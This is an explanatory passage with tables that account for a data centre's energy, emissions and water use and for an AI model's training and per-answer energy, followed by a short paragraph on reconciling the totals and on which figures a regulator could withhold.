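| IT energy | 100 GWh | Rack meters |
| Cooling units inside racks | 0 GWh | Separate meters; any use counts as overhead |
| PUE | 1.20 (class B) | Total ÷ IT energy |
| Emissions, local grid | 36,000 tonnes | 300 g per kilowatt-hour |
| Emissions, annual certificates | 0 tonnes | Certificates for 120 GWh |
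| Emissions, hourly matching | 24,000 tonnes | Half the electricity matched |
| Water taken in | 200 million litres: 150 reclaimed, 30 river, 20 drinking | Intake meters |
| Water taken in on the peak day | At least 548,000 litres, the average for the year | Intake meters, read daily |
| Water returned | 50 million litres, four times as salty as the supply | Drain meter |
| Water consumed | 150 million litres | Intake less discharge |
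| WUE, fresh water entering | 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour (class D) | River and drinking water ÷ IT energy |
| Water consumed at power stations | 108 to 540 million litres | Estimate, not part of the site's total |

| The model and its assistant | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP, above the EU threshold | Commission's guidelines |
| Training energy | 12 GWh, of which 10 at the racks | Host's readings |
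| Experiments outside the threshold | 95.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 108 GWh | Developer's estimate at the same energy per operation; other sites |
| Median answer | 0.20 Wh at the racks, 0.24 Wh with overhead | Host's readings and request logs |
| Mean answer | 1.32 Wh at the racks, 1.58 Wh with overhead | Host's readings and request logs |
| All answers | 15.8 GWh | 10 billion × the mean |
| Other customers of the site | 92.2 GWh | Host's readings |

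The energy used for training, answers and other customers adds up to the 120 GWh on the main meter. If the host left its idle servers out of every customer's share, the sum would fall short and an auditor would ask why. The town could see the whole site table. The number of answers and information about the experiments are more sensitive, so a regulator could withhold them for a year, after which a competitor would learn much less from them.
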